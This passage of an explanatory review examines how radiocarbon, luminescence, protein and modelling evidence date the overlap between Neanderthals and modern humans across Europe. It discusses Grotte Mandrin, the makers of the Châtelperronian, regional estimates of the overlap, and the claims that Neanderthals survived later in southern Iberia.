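These dates are for the layer, and the tooth could in principle have moved down from a younger one. In *Neanderthals and humans agreed about one thing* (2022), a news report on the find, Sahra Talamo calls for the team to date the tooth directly. Radiocarbon could give only a minimum age for a tooth 54,000 years old, but even that would rule out a tooth from the much later Protoaurignacian. The condition of the site makes a displaced tooth less likely, since *Convergent Evidence of Eagle Talons Used by Late Neanderthals in Europe* rates the preservation of the sediments in layers E and F as excellent, and the dates show no major reversals.

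Other specialists question the identification. Shara Bailey, who studies fossil teeth, called it "not a slam dunk", according to Smithsonian magazine's *54,000 Years Ago, Humans and Neanderthals May Have Inhabited Europe Together*. The tooth might have come from a Neanderthal child with unusual teeth. The different reconstructions and the partial analysis deal with the problem of the worn tips, but measurements can't show how much Neanderthal milk teeth varied if few of them have survived.

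In Science News' *Homo sapiens may have reached Europe 10,000 years earlier than previously thought*, the evolutionary biologist Clive Finlayson argues that one modern human tooth can't prove that modern humans, rather than Neanderthals, made the tools around it.

Ludovic Slimak replies that the tools are separate evidence for modern humans. He compared them with tools from Ksar Akil in Lebanon, where excavators also found modern human remains, and concluded that people at both sites made their points by the same sequence of steps. The proportions of the points' tips also did not differ significantly. The archaeologist Gilbert Tostevin, who was not involved, told Smithsonian magazine that this comparison "works very well".

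The similar proportions are weak evidence of a link, because points made for the same use could have similar tips whoever made them. The shared sequence of steps is harder to explain by chance. But the published dates for the Ksar Akil layers run from more than 44,600 years ago to about 39,000, so the supposed parent tradition looks several thousand years younger than its French offshoot. Slimak and colleagues answer that the chronology of Ksar Akil is unsettled and that similar tools at Boker Tachtit in Israel probably began before 50,000 years ago. Nobody has found sites that connect Lebanon with the Rhône, but the anthropologist Christian Tryon pointed out that people may have travelled along coasts that are now under water.

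The tooth probably belonged to a modern human, and the simplest assumption is that this person's group made the tools. A second fossil or DNA would make both conclusions much safer. Four other sites in the Rhône valley have Neronian tools, but excavators dug most of these sites between 1869 and 1950, and the few Neronian tools they kept seem to be mixed with Mousterian ones.

Mandrin also has unusually precise evidence of the time between occupations. Fires left soot on the walls, and thin mineral crusts formed over it. Pieces of the wall later fell into the layers, and their sequence of soot and crust can be read rather like tree rings. The team estimates from these pieces that only about a year passed between the last Neanderthal fire of layer F and the first fire of layer E. *Neanderthals and humans agreed about one thing* reports that the new group then used the shelter for about 40 years.

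Luminescence dating cannot detect a gap of one year. If the estimate is right and modern humans made layer E, both populations must have lived in or near the valley at the same time, but the team found no sign that either group had adopted the other's way of making tools. If Neanderthals made layer E, the soot shows only that one Neanderthal group followed another.

### Who made the Châtelperronian?

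For a long time, the evidence that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian came from two French sites. At one of them, Saint-Césaire, excavators found a well-preserved Neanderthal skeleton in a level they attributed to the Châtelperronian. Brad Gravina and colleagues later re-examined the stone tools from that level and found very few Châtelperronian pieces, mixed with a large majority of Mousterian ones. The skeleton is therefore no longer evidence of who made the Châtelperronian, although it still has a direct date of 42,206 to 39,960 cal BP.

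André Leroi-Gourhan excavated the Grotte du Renne at Arcy-sur-Cure, south-east of Paris, between 1949 and 1963. Three Châtelperronian layers, numbered X, IX and VIII from the bottom up, lie between the Mousterian and the Aurignacian. They contain ornaments, bone tools and human remains. Gicqueau, Schuh and colleagues (2023), in *Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection*, count 64 human remains from these layers, of which 38 have Neanderthal features or DNA.

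Critics argue that the layers are mixed, and that either the Neanderthal bones moved up from the Mousterian or the ornaments moved down from the Aurignacian. Radiocarbon dating at first supported them. In 2010 Higham and colleagues published 31 dates from the cave, which varied so much within layers that the team could no longer be confident that the human remains and the artefacts belonged together. In 2012 Hublin and colleagues dated 40 well-preserved bones and found ages that fitted the order of the layers. Villa and Roebroeks report that, according to the new dates, the Châtelperronian there began between 44,970 and 44,520 cal BP and ended between 41,300 and 40,570 cal BP, both at 68.2% probability.

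The second set is probably the better guide to the age of the layers, because good collagen is less likely to give false ages. But dating can't prove that every bead or tooth stayed where it was dropped. Other researchers fitted broken pieces back together and found that objects had moved, though mostly within a single layer. Gicqueau and colleagues still want a full study of the site like the one that changed the interpretation of Saint-Césaire.

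Proteins then provided a more direct test. In 2016 Frido Welker and colleagues used ZooMS on unidentifiable bone fragments from the Châtelperronian layers and identified 28 as human. They found that the proteins in these bones included a variant of a rare collagen, type X, that is typical of Neanderthals and their relatives. Mitochondrial DNA from two skull fragments was also of Neanderthal type. One fragment, AR-14, is directly dated to 42,370 to 40,778 cal BP on IntCal20. The Mousterian at the cave ended about 44,500 years ago, so AR-14 cannot have come up from the layer below unless its date is wrong by more than 2,000 years.

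### The infant's hip bone

In 2019 a hip bone of an infant who had died around birth was found during a new inventory of the collection. It is 32 millimetres long and comes from the lowest part of the Châtelperronian, where excavators also found 11 Neanderthal remains. Gicqueau and colleagues compared its shape with those of two Neanderthal newborns and 32 recent ones from Sudan and medieval France. In the Neanderthals, the area that forms the hip socket faces further backwards, and the upper edge of the bone curves differently. The Arcy bone resembles those of the recent infants in both respects. Its shape lies slightly outside their range, and the team attributes this difference to an early modern human lineage.

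The sample includes only two Neanderthal newborns. One of them, from Mezmaiskaya Cave, lacks part of the hip bone's upper edge, and the team reconstructed the missing part from the whole sample, which included modern infants. The curve of that edge falls just inside the range of recent humans. The difference in the hip socket is clearer, and older Neanderthal children have hip bones of the same general shape as the two newborns.

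If the hip bone is modern human, there are several ways to explain how it came to lie among Neanderthal remains.

| Explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Neanderthals made the tools, and the hip bone came down from the Aurignacian | The bone would have had to pass through almost the whole Châtelperronian sequence |
| Modern humans made the tools, and the Neanderthal bones came up from the Mousterian | AR-14 is too young, and the Mousterian layer below has only six Neanderthal remains, compared with 38 in the Châtelperronian |
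| All the human bones came from other layers | The tools would have moved too, and no study has found disturbance on that scale |
| Both populations used the cave, together or in turn, and made the same tools | Nobody has yet looked for modern human ancestry in the Arcy Neanderthals |

Directly dating the bone could show whether it came from the Aurignacian. The team has not tried this because the bone is very thin and because earlier handling, strengthening and probably casting may have contaminated it.

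Slimak goes further and attributes the whole Châtelperronian to modern humans. In his 2023 paper *The three waves*, he proposes that people from the Near East entered Europe in three migrations. He links the Châtelperronian to the second because its tools resemble small blunted blades from Ksar Akil. But the resemblance is only between stone tools, and his theory has to explain why Neanderthal remains of the same age as the Châtelperronian were in a Châtelperronian layer at Arcy.

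Some evidence fits either view. Villa and Roebroeks point to Canaule II, an open-air site in France with a single thin Châtelperronian layer. The toolmakers there made almost nothing but blades and blunted points, and pieces that fit back together show the layer is intact. The Châtelperronian is therefore a real industry rather than an accidental mixture of older and younger tools, but the site has no human bones to show who made the tools.

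*Stone tools in shifting sands*, a review of Châtelperronian research, gives the doubts about Saint-Césaire and the infant's hip bone as two reasons the debate has revived. Neanderthals remain the more likely makers, since AR-14 and the protein evidence place them at Arcy during the Châtelperronian. The hip bone leaves open whether modern humans were there too.

Even if Neanderthals made all of the Châtelperronian, they may have taken ideas from modern humans. Djakovic and colleagues note that the Protoaurignacian arrived too late to have caused the Châtelperronian to begin, although contact could have influenced its later stages. The people of Bacho Kiro and Ranis were in Europe early enough to have influenced its beginning, but no accepted find places them in France.

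### How the overlap changes

If the last Neanderthals in Europe died about 40,000 years ago, Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped on the continent for 4,400 to 5,900 years, counting from the oldest dated human bone at Bacho Kiro. The overlap is 11,700 to 16,800 years if counted from layer E at Mandrin.

No modern humans are known from most of that added time. If the soot estimate is right, the group at Mandrin used the shelter for about 40 years, and Djakovic and colleagues find no further trace of modern humans in France for at least 12,000 years. The group may have died out or left. Mandrin would then greatly lengthen the time between the first arrival and the last Neanderthal, but add only a few decades of known overlap in Europe. It would still be the best evidence for regional overlap, because both groups seem to have used the same shelter within a year of each other.

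Attributing the Châtelperronian to modern humans instead of Neanderthals would hardly change the overlap across Europe, because the industry began no earlier than the modern human occupation of Bacho Kiro. It would change the regional overlap in France and its neighbours much more. The figures below use the models of Djakovic and colleagues, which place the end of the directly dated Neanderthal fossil record between 41,757 and 39,859 years ago.

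| First modern humans in the region | Arrival (cal BP) | Overlap, from the extremes of both ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the Protoaurignacian | 42,873–41,747 | from a 10-year gap to about 3,000 years |
| Makers of the Châtelperronian | 45,343–44,248 | about 2,500 to 5,500 years |

Attributing the Châtelperronian to modern humans would thus add about 2,500 years. The industry would no longer be evidence of late Neanderthals, but the directly dated bones from Arcy, Saint-Césaire and La Ferrassie would still be. Unless contamination has made all three dates too young, the bones show that Neanderthals were still in France about 41,000 years ago, whoever made the tools.

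The teeth from Cavallo are no longer the only human remains linked to the Uluzzian in Italy. *Direct evidence that late Neanderthal occupation precedes a technological shift* describes two milk molars from Roccia San Sebastiano, north of Naples. Three statistical methods classified the tooth found with Mousterian tools as Neanderthal and the one found with Uluzzian tools as modern human. This supports the view that modern humans made the Uluzzian, independently of the evidence from Cavallo. However, the Uluzzian layer dates to between 42,640 and 42,380 cal BP, more than two thousand years after the industry began, so it can't confirm that modern humans had reached Italy by 45,000 years ago.

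## Region by region: overlaps in some places, gaps in others

Neanderthals and modern humans shared Europe for several thousand years, but estimates for individual regions vary widely. For France and northern Spain together, one study estimates an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years. On the Cantabrian coast of northern Spain, the last Mousterian layers are about 4,400 years older than those of the next industry. These results depend heavily on where researchers draw a region's borders and which people they credit with each industry.

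### Optimal linear estimation

The youngest known find is almost always older than the true end, so researchers can use optimal linear estimation to estimate the missing time from the spacing of the youngest dates. The method comes from conservation science, where David Roberts and Andrew Solow applied it to the extinction of the dodo. *Reconstructing the full temporal range of archaeological phenomena from sparse data* (Key, Roberts and Jarić, 2021) explains how it works for archaeological finds.

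The researcher enters the five to ten youngest dates, each from a separate occurrence, such as a different site. If these dates are close together, the end probably came soon after the last one, since otherwise someone would have found a younger site. If they are far apart, the population or industry was probably thinning out and could have lasted much longer without leaving a known trace. To estimate a beginning, the researcher runs the same calculation backwards on the oldest dates.

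The method assumes that the last few dates roughly follow a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that can stop abruptly or tail off slowly. The spacing of the dates determines which curve fits. The estimated end is then a weighted sum of the dates,

*T* = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*t*ₖ,

where *t*₁ is the youngest of the *k* dates, *t*ₖ is the oldest, and the weights add up to 1. This sum makes the method "linear", and it is "optimal" because the weights minimise the expected squared error. The youngest date gets a weight above 1 and the older ones together get a negative weight, which pushes the result beyond the youngest find. If finds occur at a constant rate until the end, the sum reduces to

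*T* = *t*₁ − (*t*ₖ − *t*₁)/*k*.

Ten such finds between 1,900 and 1,000 years ago would put the end 90 years after the youngest, at 910 years ago.

Key and colleagues give four examples in which the youngest find is 1,000 years old. With ten dates that gradually become rarer, the estimated end comes 35 years after that find. With only five of those dates, it comes 43 years after. If many of the dates fall just before the last one, the gap is 11 years, and if few do, it is 58. The method also gives a date after which the phenomenon has at most a 5% chance of having continued.

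Optimal linear estimation suits gradual endings. Key and colleagues suggest other techniques for sudden ones, such as a volcanic eruption or the rapid replacement of one type of artefact by another. Researchers dispute whether the Neanderthals were rapidly replaced. If they were, optimal linear estimation would date their end too late and make their overlap with modern humans too long.

### France and northern Spain

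Djakovic and colleagues were the first to use the method on an overlap between Palaeolithic industries. They collected 66 radiocarbon dates from 18 sites in France, northern Spain and Belgium, all measured since 2000 on ultrafiltered bone, tooth or antler, and recalibrated them with IntCal20. Of these, 28 are for the Châtelperronian, 28 for the Protoaurignacian and 10 for Neanderthal remains.

The team used only some of these dates in its estimates, because several dates from one layer do not count as separate occurrences. It used the oldest Protoaurignacian date from each of nine sites, the eight youngest Châtelperronian dates from seven sites, and the dates for all ten Neanderthals, six of them from Belgium.

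A calibrated date is a range, but the method requires single years, so the team ran each model in two ways. One used the mean of each range. The other drew a random year from each range, calculated the result, repeated this 10,000 times and took the average.

| | Mean dates | Resampled dates |
|---|---|---|
| Protoaurignacian begins (cal BP) | 42,269 | 42,653 |
| Neanderthals end (cal BP) | 40,870 | 40,457 |
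| Châtelperronian ends (cal BP) | 39,894 | 39,798 |
| Protoaurignacian start minus Neanderthal end | 1,399 years | 2,196 years |
| Protoaurignacian start minus Châtelperronian end | 2,375 years | 2,855 years |

The published range of 1,400 to 2,900 years runs from the smallest of these four differences to the largest. Each difference is a best estimate, so the range is not a margin of error. The overlap with directly dated Neanderthals is 1,400 to 2,200 years. The longer figures apply only if Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian until its end, and researchers disagree about who made it.

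The 5% limits give a better idea of the uncertainty. With resampled dates, there is at most a 5% chance that the Protoaurignacian began before 44,172 cal BP and at most a 5% chance that the Neanderthals survived after 38,752 cal BP, a difference of 5,420 years. The Châtelperronian's limit is 37,572 cal BP, which makes the difference 6,600 years. With mean dates, the differences are about 3,700 and 5,600 years. An early arrival and a late end are unlikely to coincide, so the true overlap is probably well below these figures. The paper has no matching limits for a shorter overlap.

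The team also ran Bayesian models on the same dates. The Bayesian ranges for the start of the Protoaurignacian and the end of the Neanderthals include the new estimates, and the midpoints of the two ranges are about 1,500 years apart. The methods agree less well on the end of the Châtelperronian. The Bayesian model puts it between 41,081 and 40,138 cal BP, and optimal linear estimation puts it at least 240 years later, possibly because the Bayesian model assumes an abrupt stop while optimal linear estimation allows for a slow decline. The Bayesian ranges imply that the Protoaurignacian and the Châtelperronian overlapped for about 700 to 2,700 years.

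Djakovic and colleagues regard the new method as independent confirmation of the earlier Bayesian results. The calculation is different, but an error in the dates would affect both methods. If, for example, contamination has made the French Neanderthals look too young, as it did with several Belgian ones, both estimates of the overlap are too long.

### Weak points in the estimate

Resampling lengthens the estimated overlap. Suppose ten Neanderthals all died 41,000 years ago and each has a date range 2,000 years wide. If a program draws one year from each range with equal probability, the youngest of the ten draws will on average be about 820 years too young. The calculation then places the population's disappearance even later than that draw. Similarly, the oldest draws make the Protoaurignacian appear to start too early.

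Djakovic and colleagues gave every year in a calibrated range the same chance of being drawn, although the middle of a range is usually more likely than its edges. A bell-shaped distribution would still make the youngest draw about 770 years too young, so the larger problem is that resampling adds random error to measured dates that already contain it. The team considers the resampled version more cautious because it takes the uncertainty of the dates into account, but for the length of the overlap, the lower figures from the mean dates are more cautious.

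The number of sites is small, although the method is designed for sparse data. Djakovic and colleagues point out that the youngest and oldest dates in each group lie close together, and take this as a sign that the record has no large gaps. But the date range for a single Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire is more than 2,000 years wide. The method depends on the spacing between dates, and with ranges that wide, much of the spacing is due to chance.

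A single site can also greatly affect the estimated overlap. The Grotte du Renne supplied two of the eight Châtelperronian dates. Gicqueau and colleagues report that one model of the cave places the change from the Châtelperronian to the Aurignacian at 41,000 cal BP and another at 39,500. This 1,500-year difference is longer than the lowest estimate of the overlap for the whole region.

The date when modern humans arrived in France and northern Spain depends entirely on Protoaurignacian tools. According to Djakovic and colleagues, the only published human remains from Protoaurignacian layers are two milk teeth from Italy. The shape of the tooth from Riparo Bombrini and the mitochondrial DNA of the one from Fumane identify them as modern human. No similar find confirms who made the tools in France or northern Spain. It was probably modern humans, but Djakovic and colleagues call this far from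 certain.

### A frontier moving north

The oldest Protoaurignacian dates come from the southern part of the study area, at sites such as Isturitz and Gatzarria in the French Basque Country, Labeko Koba in the Spanish Basque Country and L'Arbreda in Catalonia. These date ranges overlap almost entirely with those of three Neanderthals found farther north, at Saint-Césaire, La Ferrassie and the Grotte du Renne. Djakovic and colleagues suggest that modern humans settled the south first and then moved north, where the Châtelperronian still existed.

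Their maps show each industry at a site for the whole period between its oldest and youngest possible dates. The team acknowledges that this makes occupations look longer than they were, so the maps are better evidence of where the oldest dates are than of how long anyone stayed.

If modern humans spread gradually across a region, they could have overlapped with Neanderthals for a long time in the region but very little, or not at all, in any one place. Isturitz is roughly 600 kilometres from the Grotte du Renne. If modern humans took 2,000 years to cover that distance, they advanced about 300 metres a year. The Neanderthals in each valley could have disappeared within a generation of the newcomers' arrival, or even before it, and the regional overlap would still be 2,000 years.

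### The gap in Cantabria

The Cantabrian region is a narrow strip between the mountains and the Atlantic that includes Asturias, Cantabria and the Spanish Basque Country. Marín-Arroyo, Rios-Garaizar and colleagues (2018), in *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition*, took 51 samples from 13 sites in the region, choosing bones that people had cut or broken. Ultrafiltered collagen from 46 of the samples gave a result.

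Thirteen of the new dates did not fit the industry archaeologists had assigned to the layer. Supposedly Aurignacian levels at El Otero were only about 15,000 to 10,000 radiocarbon years old, and a bone from a much older level at Amalda was medieval. Excavators had misjudged some layers. In other cases, bones had moved or museums had mixed them up. The team kept 30 of the new dates and combined them with 61 earlier ones in Bayesian models.

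In these models, the Mousterian ends between 47,900 and 45,100 cal BP, and the Châtelperronian begins between 42,900 and 41,700. The gap between them is 2,700 to 5,800 years at 95.4% probability, with a median of about 4,400. In Catalonia, at the other end of the Pyrenees, people kept making Mousterian tools until shortly before 42,000 years ago.

Marín-Arroyo and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Neanderthals may have vanished from the region, and makers of the Châtelperronian may have moved in much later from south-western France, where the industry had begun earlier. Or people may have lived there throughout, at sites that nobody has found. The gap did not change much when the team removed the oldest and youngest dates for each industry, so it is less likely that a few bad samples created it.

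The date for the Châtelperronian is less secure because only one Châtelperronian level in the region, at Labeko Koba, has reliable dates. An older Châtelperronian site would shorten the gap. Recalibration from IntCal13 to IntCal20 could also shorten it by making the Mousterian dates younger, but a gap with a median of 4,400 years would probably remain.

The end of the Châtelperronian is even less clear. In the model, it overlaps with the Aurignacian by a median of 90 years, but the 95.4% range runs from an overlap of 1,750 years to a gap of 1,400. The result depends on a single date from El Castillo of 38,600 ± 1,000 radiocarbon years. Without it, the Aurignacian would begin about 1,200 years later, and the median would become a gap of about 1,100 years. According to *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a 2025 modelling study, the movements of the Châtelperronian's makers are too fine-scaled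 for current dating methods.

Neanderthals and modern humans therefore overlapped in Cantabria either very briefly or not at all. If Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, they returned to the region after several thousand years and disappeared again at about the time modern humans arrived. If modern humans made it, they entered a region that Neanderthals had left long before. No identifiable human remains have been found there with the latest Mousterian, Châtelperronian or earliest Aurignacian tools, and the tools alone are not enough to determine which of these happened.

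### Sixteen regions compared

Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, used one method across Europe. They compiled 1,544 dates, defined 16 regions by climate, plant growth and animal species, and modelled when each population's industries began or ended. They attributed the Mousterian and Châtelperronian to Neanderthals, and the Uluzzian, Initial Upper Palaeolithic and Aurignacian to modern humans.

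The table gives the most probable dates from the broader of the study's two selections, which has 960 dates. The last column shows the difference between the two dates for each region. The table leaves out the sixteenth region, the northern plateau of Spain, because the study has no arrival date for modern humans there.

| Region | Neanderthal industries end (cal BP) | Modern human industries begin (cal BP) | Difference in years |
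|---|---|---|---|
| Rhône basin | 36,740 | 46,230 | overlap of 9,490 |
| Lower Danube | 37,790 | 45,730 | overlap of 7,940 |
| Upper Danube | 38,020 | 45,020 | overlap of 7,000 |
| Mediterranean Iberia | 36,650 | 42,630 | overlap of 5,980 |
| Aquitaine | 38,260 | 43,030 | overlap of 4,770 |
| Mediterranean Italy | 39,680 | 44,100 | overlap of 4,420 |
| Cantabria | 40,780 | 43,670 | overlap of 2,890 |
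| Foothills of the Alps | 41,860 | 44,300 | overlap of 2,440 |
| North-eastern Iberia | 40,880 | 42,530 | overlap of 1,650 |
| Liguria | 40,480 | 41,450 | overlap of 970 |
| Adriatic | 42,880 | 42,980 | overlap of 100 |
| Britain | 43,310 | 42,160 | gap of 1,150 |
| Northern Europe | 41,750 | 39,930 | gap of 1,820 |
| Carpathians | 44,540 | 42,160 | gap of 2,380 |
| Mediterranean Balkans | 44,850 | 39,280 | gap of 5,570 |

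The contrast between regions is more reliable than the individual figures, which have very wide margins of error. On the lower Danube, for example, the 95% range for the end of the Neanderthal industries runs from 39,940 to 29,280 cal BP. The ranges come from ChronoModel, a program that gives wider ranges than OxCal.

Many of the longest overlaps shrink with better samples. Carnivores used the same caves as people, so a bone from a Mousterian layer may have nothing to do with Neanderthals. The team's stricter selection contains 626 dates, all from material that people had brought in or altered, such as cut-marked bone and charcoal. With these dates, the overlap falls from 9,490 to 2,440 years in the Rhône basin, from 7,000 to 3,320 on the upper Danube and from 4,770 to 2,280 in Aquitaine. The reduced Aquitaine figure is within the range that Djakovic and colleagues found for France and northern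 Spain. The overlap in Mediterranean Iberia hardly changes, but that overlap depends on disputed late dates from the south.

Cantabria has an overlap in the 2023 study and a gap in the 2018 one, although Ana Marín-Arroyo worked on both. This is mainly because the 2023 study combines the Mousterian and the Châtelperronian into a single Neanderthal phase, which hides the gap between them. Even so, its overlap of 2,890 years is far longer than the median overlap of 90 years between the Châtelperronian and the Aurignacian in the 2018 model. The choice of model and samples can therefore change a regional estimate by thousands of years.

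### Prey and the length of the overlap

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues then asked whether the food supply could explain the differences. They used a climate simulation to estimate how much plant matter grew in each region, then calculated how many herbivores of each species the land could feed. To test the calculation, they compared its results for modern ecosystems with 674 recorded population densities. The correlation was 0.64, so the method captures broad differences but can't replace a count of Ice Age animals.

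The overlap was longer where the land could support more small herbivores (under 20 kilograms) and medium-sized ones (20 to 300 kilograms). This correlation held with both selections of dates and when the disputed Châtelperronian and Uluzzian were excluded. Large herbivores, such as bison and mammoths, made no difference to the length of the overlap. The team attributes this pattern to predators putting less pressure on very large animals, and to plentiful smaller prey easing competition among all the hunters in a region.

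Medium-sized animals such as deer probably made up most of both populations' diets. Neanderthals lasted longer where these animals were more abundant, and this abundance accounts for 32% to 82% of the regional variation in when they disappeared. In regions without an overlap, plant growth was on average 27% lower and less stable.

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues stress that a correlation does not prove a cause. The finds may also be biased. Regions with more prey could support more people, who would have left more sites. Archaeologists would then be more likely to find traces of the first modern humans and the last Neanderthals there, so the measured overlap would be longer even if the true overlap was the same everywhere. Food supply remains a plausible explanation, since hunters who depend on scarce or unreliable game are more likely to die out or leave, with or without competitors.

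The regional pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern humans quickly wiped out the Neanderthals wherever they went. In eastern Europe, Neanderthal industries lasted longest on the lower Danube, where modern humans arrived first. In the Carpathians and the southern Balkans, those industries had already ended before modern humans arrived. If these gaps are real, modern humans can hardly have caused the Neanderthals' disappearance in those two regions.

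### How new finds change the map

Some of the gaps in central and northern Europe are in doubt. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues left out the Lincombian–Ranisian–Jerzmanowician industry because no identified human remains were then associated with it. *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, the 2024 study of bones from Ranis in Germany, has since linked the industry to modern humans. An arrival 45,000 years ago would turn northern Europe's gap of 1,820 years into an overlap of more than 3,000 years. The British gap is also uncertain because the industry occurs there too.

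The 2023 study also omits the Szeletian and the Bohunician. If modern humans made these industries, other gaps in central Europe could close in the same way.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that Neanderthals and modern humans may not have overlapped in Belgium, even if they did in northern Europe as a whole. The Ranis study describes a patchwork of separate populations and industries.

On the lower Danube, the date for modern humans' arrival is much better supported than the date for the Neanderthals' disappearance. *Curated character of the Initial Upper Palaeolithic lithic artefact assemblages* describes the area around Bacho Kiro as a likely starting point for migration up the river, and the directly dated human bones from the cave agree well with an arrival about 45,700 years ago. The estimated overlap of almost 8,000 years assumes that Neanderthals survived there until 37,790 cal BP.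 If they disappeared by 40,000 years ago, as they seem to have done in most of Europe, the overlap would be about 5,700 years.

Neanderthals and modern humans may have been neighbours in the Rhône valley. *Multi-method dating reveals 200 ka of Middle Palaeolithic occupation*, a 2024 study of the Maras rock shelter, places Neanderthals there until as late as 39,280 cal BP. At Grotte Mandrin, about 25 kilometres away, the Protoaurignacian layer begins between 44,000 and 41,550 cal BP. If Neanderthals did stay at Maras until 39,280 cal BP, they lived near modern humans for more than 2,000 years. But that is the latest date the Maras model gives, so they may have left earlier and the overlap may have been much shorter.

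### Why the layers do not alternate

The clearest sign that Neanderthals and modern humans shared a landscape would be a cave where their layers alternate. *The three waves* identifies only one such case in the world, at Grotte Mandrin, and it dates from more than ten thousand years before the final overlap.

No site has a reliable sequence of this kind from the final overlap. In France and northern Spain, the Protoaurignacian always lies above the Châtelperronian. In Italy, *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* reports that the order is equally fixed in the most complete sequences, with the Mousterian at the bottom, then the Uluzzian, then the Aurignacian.

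Part of the explanation is that the industries began at different times. The Châtelperronian started roughly 1,600 to 3,100 years before the Protoaurignacian, so many of its layers formed before modern humans with Protoaurignacian tools had reached the region. Those layers would lie beneath the Protoaurignacian ones however the two groups behaved later. A frontier moving north would also pass each cave only once, leaving a single change of industry at every site.

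Sediment that builds up slowly can also hide short visits, as it may have at Bacho Kiro. If Neanderthals and modern humans had taken turns using a cave every few decades, their tools would probably have ended up in the same layer, and archaeologists would have good reason to suspect that the layer had been disturbed.

The fixed order is therefore fairly good evidence that the two populations did not repeatedly take over the same caves for centuries at a time. We can infer little from it about whether they lived in neighbouring valleys or met briefly in the open. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues point out that species with similar diets often coexist by keeping to separate places. Most of the sites in their study have a break between the last Neanderthal layer and the first modern human one, so modern humans may often have moved into caves that had been empty for some time, even while Neanderthals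 still lived elsewhere in the region.

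## Claims that Neanderthals survived later in southern Iberia and elsewhere

Neanderthals had disappeared from most of Europe by about 40,000 years ago, but some archaeologists think they survived in southern Iberia for at least another 3,000 years. Better dating has removed most of the evidence for this. The strongest remaining evidence comes from Cueva Antón, a cave in Murcia, south-eastern Spain, where Mousterian tools lie above charcoal about 37,000 years old.

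### Gorham's Cave

The best-known claim comes from Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar. Clive Finlayson's team excavated Mousterian tools and charcoal at the back of the cave. In *Late survival of Neanderthals at the southernmost extreme of Europe* (2006), they concluded that Neanderthals had lived there until 28,000 radiocarbon years ago, or about 32,000 calendar years ago. Some of the charcoal might be only 24,000 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Traces of Later Neanderthal Survival Found in Spanish Cave* (2006).

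Finlayson thinks Neanderthals survived later in Gibraltar because it was a refuge. *Variation in Lithic Technological Strategies among the Neanderthals of Gibraltar* describes the area as the wettest, warmest and most stable part of southern Iberia at the time. Its Neanderthals ate red deer, ibex, rabbits, seals, tortoises, shellfish and pine nuts, so they didn't depend on any one kind of prey.

According to the University of Toronto Magazine, the excavators found no Neanderthal fossils with the tools, so the claim depends on the tools and the charcoal being the same age. The charcoal from this one layer ranges from 23,780 ± 540 to 32,560 ± 780 radiocarbon years. The layer directly above contains Solutrean tools, which modern humans made much later, and several thousand years of sediment are missing between the two layers. Zilhão, Anesin and colleagues (2017), in *Precise dating of the Middle-to-Upper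 Paleolithic transition in Murcia*, therefore suspect that the younger charcoal moved down from above. They do support late survival, but only until about 37,000 years ago.

*Pego do Diabo (Loures, Portugal)*, a cave study, adds an argument based on population size. To survive for thousands of years as a separate population, hunter-gatherers need a mating network of at least several hundred people. At the low densities of the time, that many people would have needed a territory far larger than Gibraltar and its surroundings. But by about 36,000 years ago, modern humans with Aurignacian tools already lived along much of the Iberian coast.

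### The Ebro frontier

The broader case for late survival is the "Ebro frontier" model, which the archaeologist João Zilhão developed in the early 1990s. It is named after the river Ebro in north-eastern Spain. In northern Spain, the Mousterian is followed in turn by the Châtelperronian, the Protoaurignacian and the Early Aurignacian. According to the model, none of these three later industries reached the rest of the peninsula, where Neanderthals kept making Mousterian tools until modern humans arrived with the still later Evolved Aurignacian.

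Zilhão (2021), in *The late persistence of the Middle Palaeolithic and Neandertals in Iberia*, bases the case for late survival there mainly on missing tools. The Châtelperron point is distinctive of the Châtelperronian, and the split-based bone point of the Early Aurignacian. After 150 years of research, archaeologists have found no accepted example of either south of the Ebro region, even among stray finds. Iberia was one of the main areas of Palaeolithic settlement, so Zilhão thinks it unlikely that people had deserted most of it. If people lived there but made none of the northern tools, they must still have been making Mousterian ones.

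Climate might explain why the boundary lasted. Zilhão and colleagues suggest that cold steppe covered the north, while forests spread in the south during mild periods and the Ebro basin turned into semi-desert during the driest ones. They admit the environmental records are still too coarse to test this. A similar boundary existed from about 22,000 to 20,000 years ago, when modern humans lived on both sides but made different tools on each. That makes a lasting barrier more plausible, but it also means that people on either side of a boundary between industries may be of the same kind.

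A gap in the southern record could mean either that nobody lived there or that Neanderthal sites remain undiscovered, so the model needs Mousterian layers reliably dated to between 42,000 and 37,000 years ago. When Zilhão first proposed it, the available dates suggested that Neanderthals had lasted up to ten thousand years longer in the south than in the north. He has since reduced his estimate of the difference to about four thousand years.

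### Testing the late dates

Wood and colleagues (2013), in *Radiocarbon dating casts doubt on the late chronology*, tried to check the dates of eleven sites by ultrafiltering collagen from animal bones. Only two had material they could date reliably: Jarama VI, a cave in Guadalajara province, and Zafarraya, a cave with Neanderthal fossils in Málaga province. The new dates for both were at least 10,000 radiocarbon years older than the previous ones.

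One bone from Zafarraya was first dated to 33,300 ± 1,200 radiocarbon years, then redated to more than 46,700. Contamination with about 1.3% to 1.6% modern carbon would account for the whole difference, according to the formula for radiocarbon age. At Jarama VI, even the top layer is more than 50,000 years old. Archaeologists had attributed that layer to the Upper Palaeolithic, but its tools turned out to be Mousterian, like those in the layers below, so the site provides no evidence about the arrival of modern humans.

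The claims of late survival at the other nine sites were not refuted. Collagen decays faster in warm ground, and many southern bones have too little left to date. At Gorham's Cave, for instance, the team could not extract collagen from animal bones, so the old date is as uncertain as before. The two successful tests are a good reason to distrust other dates obtained with the same weak treatments, but they can't show when Neanderthals left sites that nobody has managed to redate.

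To show that Neanderthals left southern Iberia early, archaeologists need sites where the end of the Mousterian itself is well dated, such as Cueva de Ardales in Málaga. According to *The nature and chronology of human occupation at the Galerías Bajas, from Cueva de Ardales*, the Middle Palaeolithic occupation of one excavated area ended around 43,000 BP at the latest, and more likely around 50,000 BP, when flowstone sealed the layers. These dates apply to only one part of the cave, and Neanderthals could have stayed longer elsewhere.

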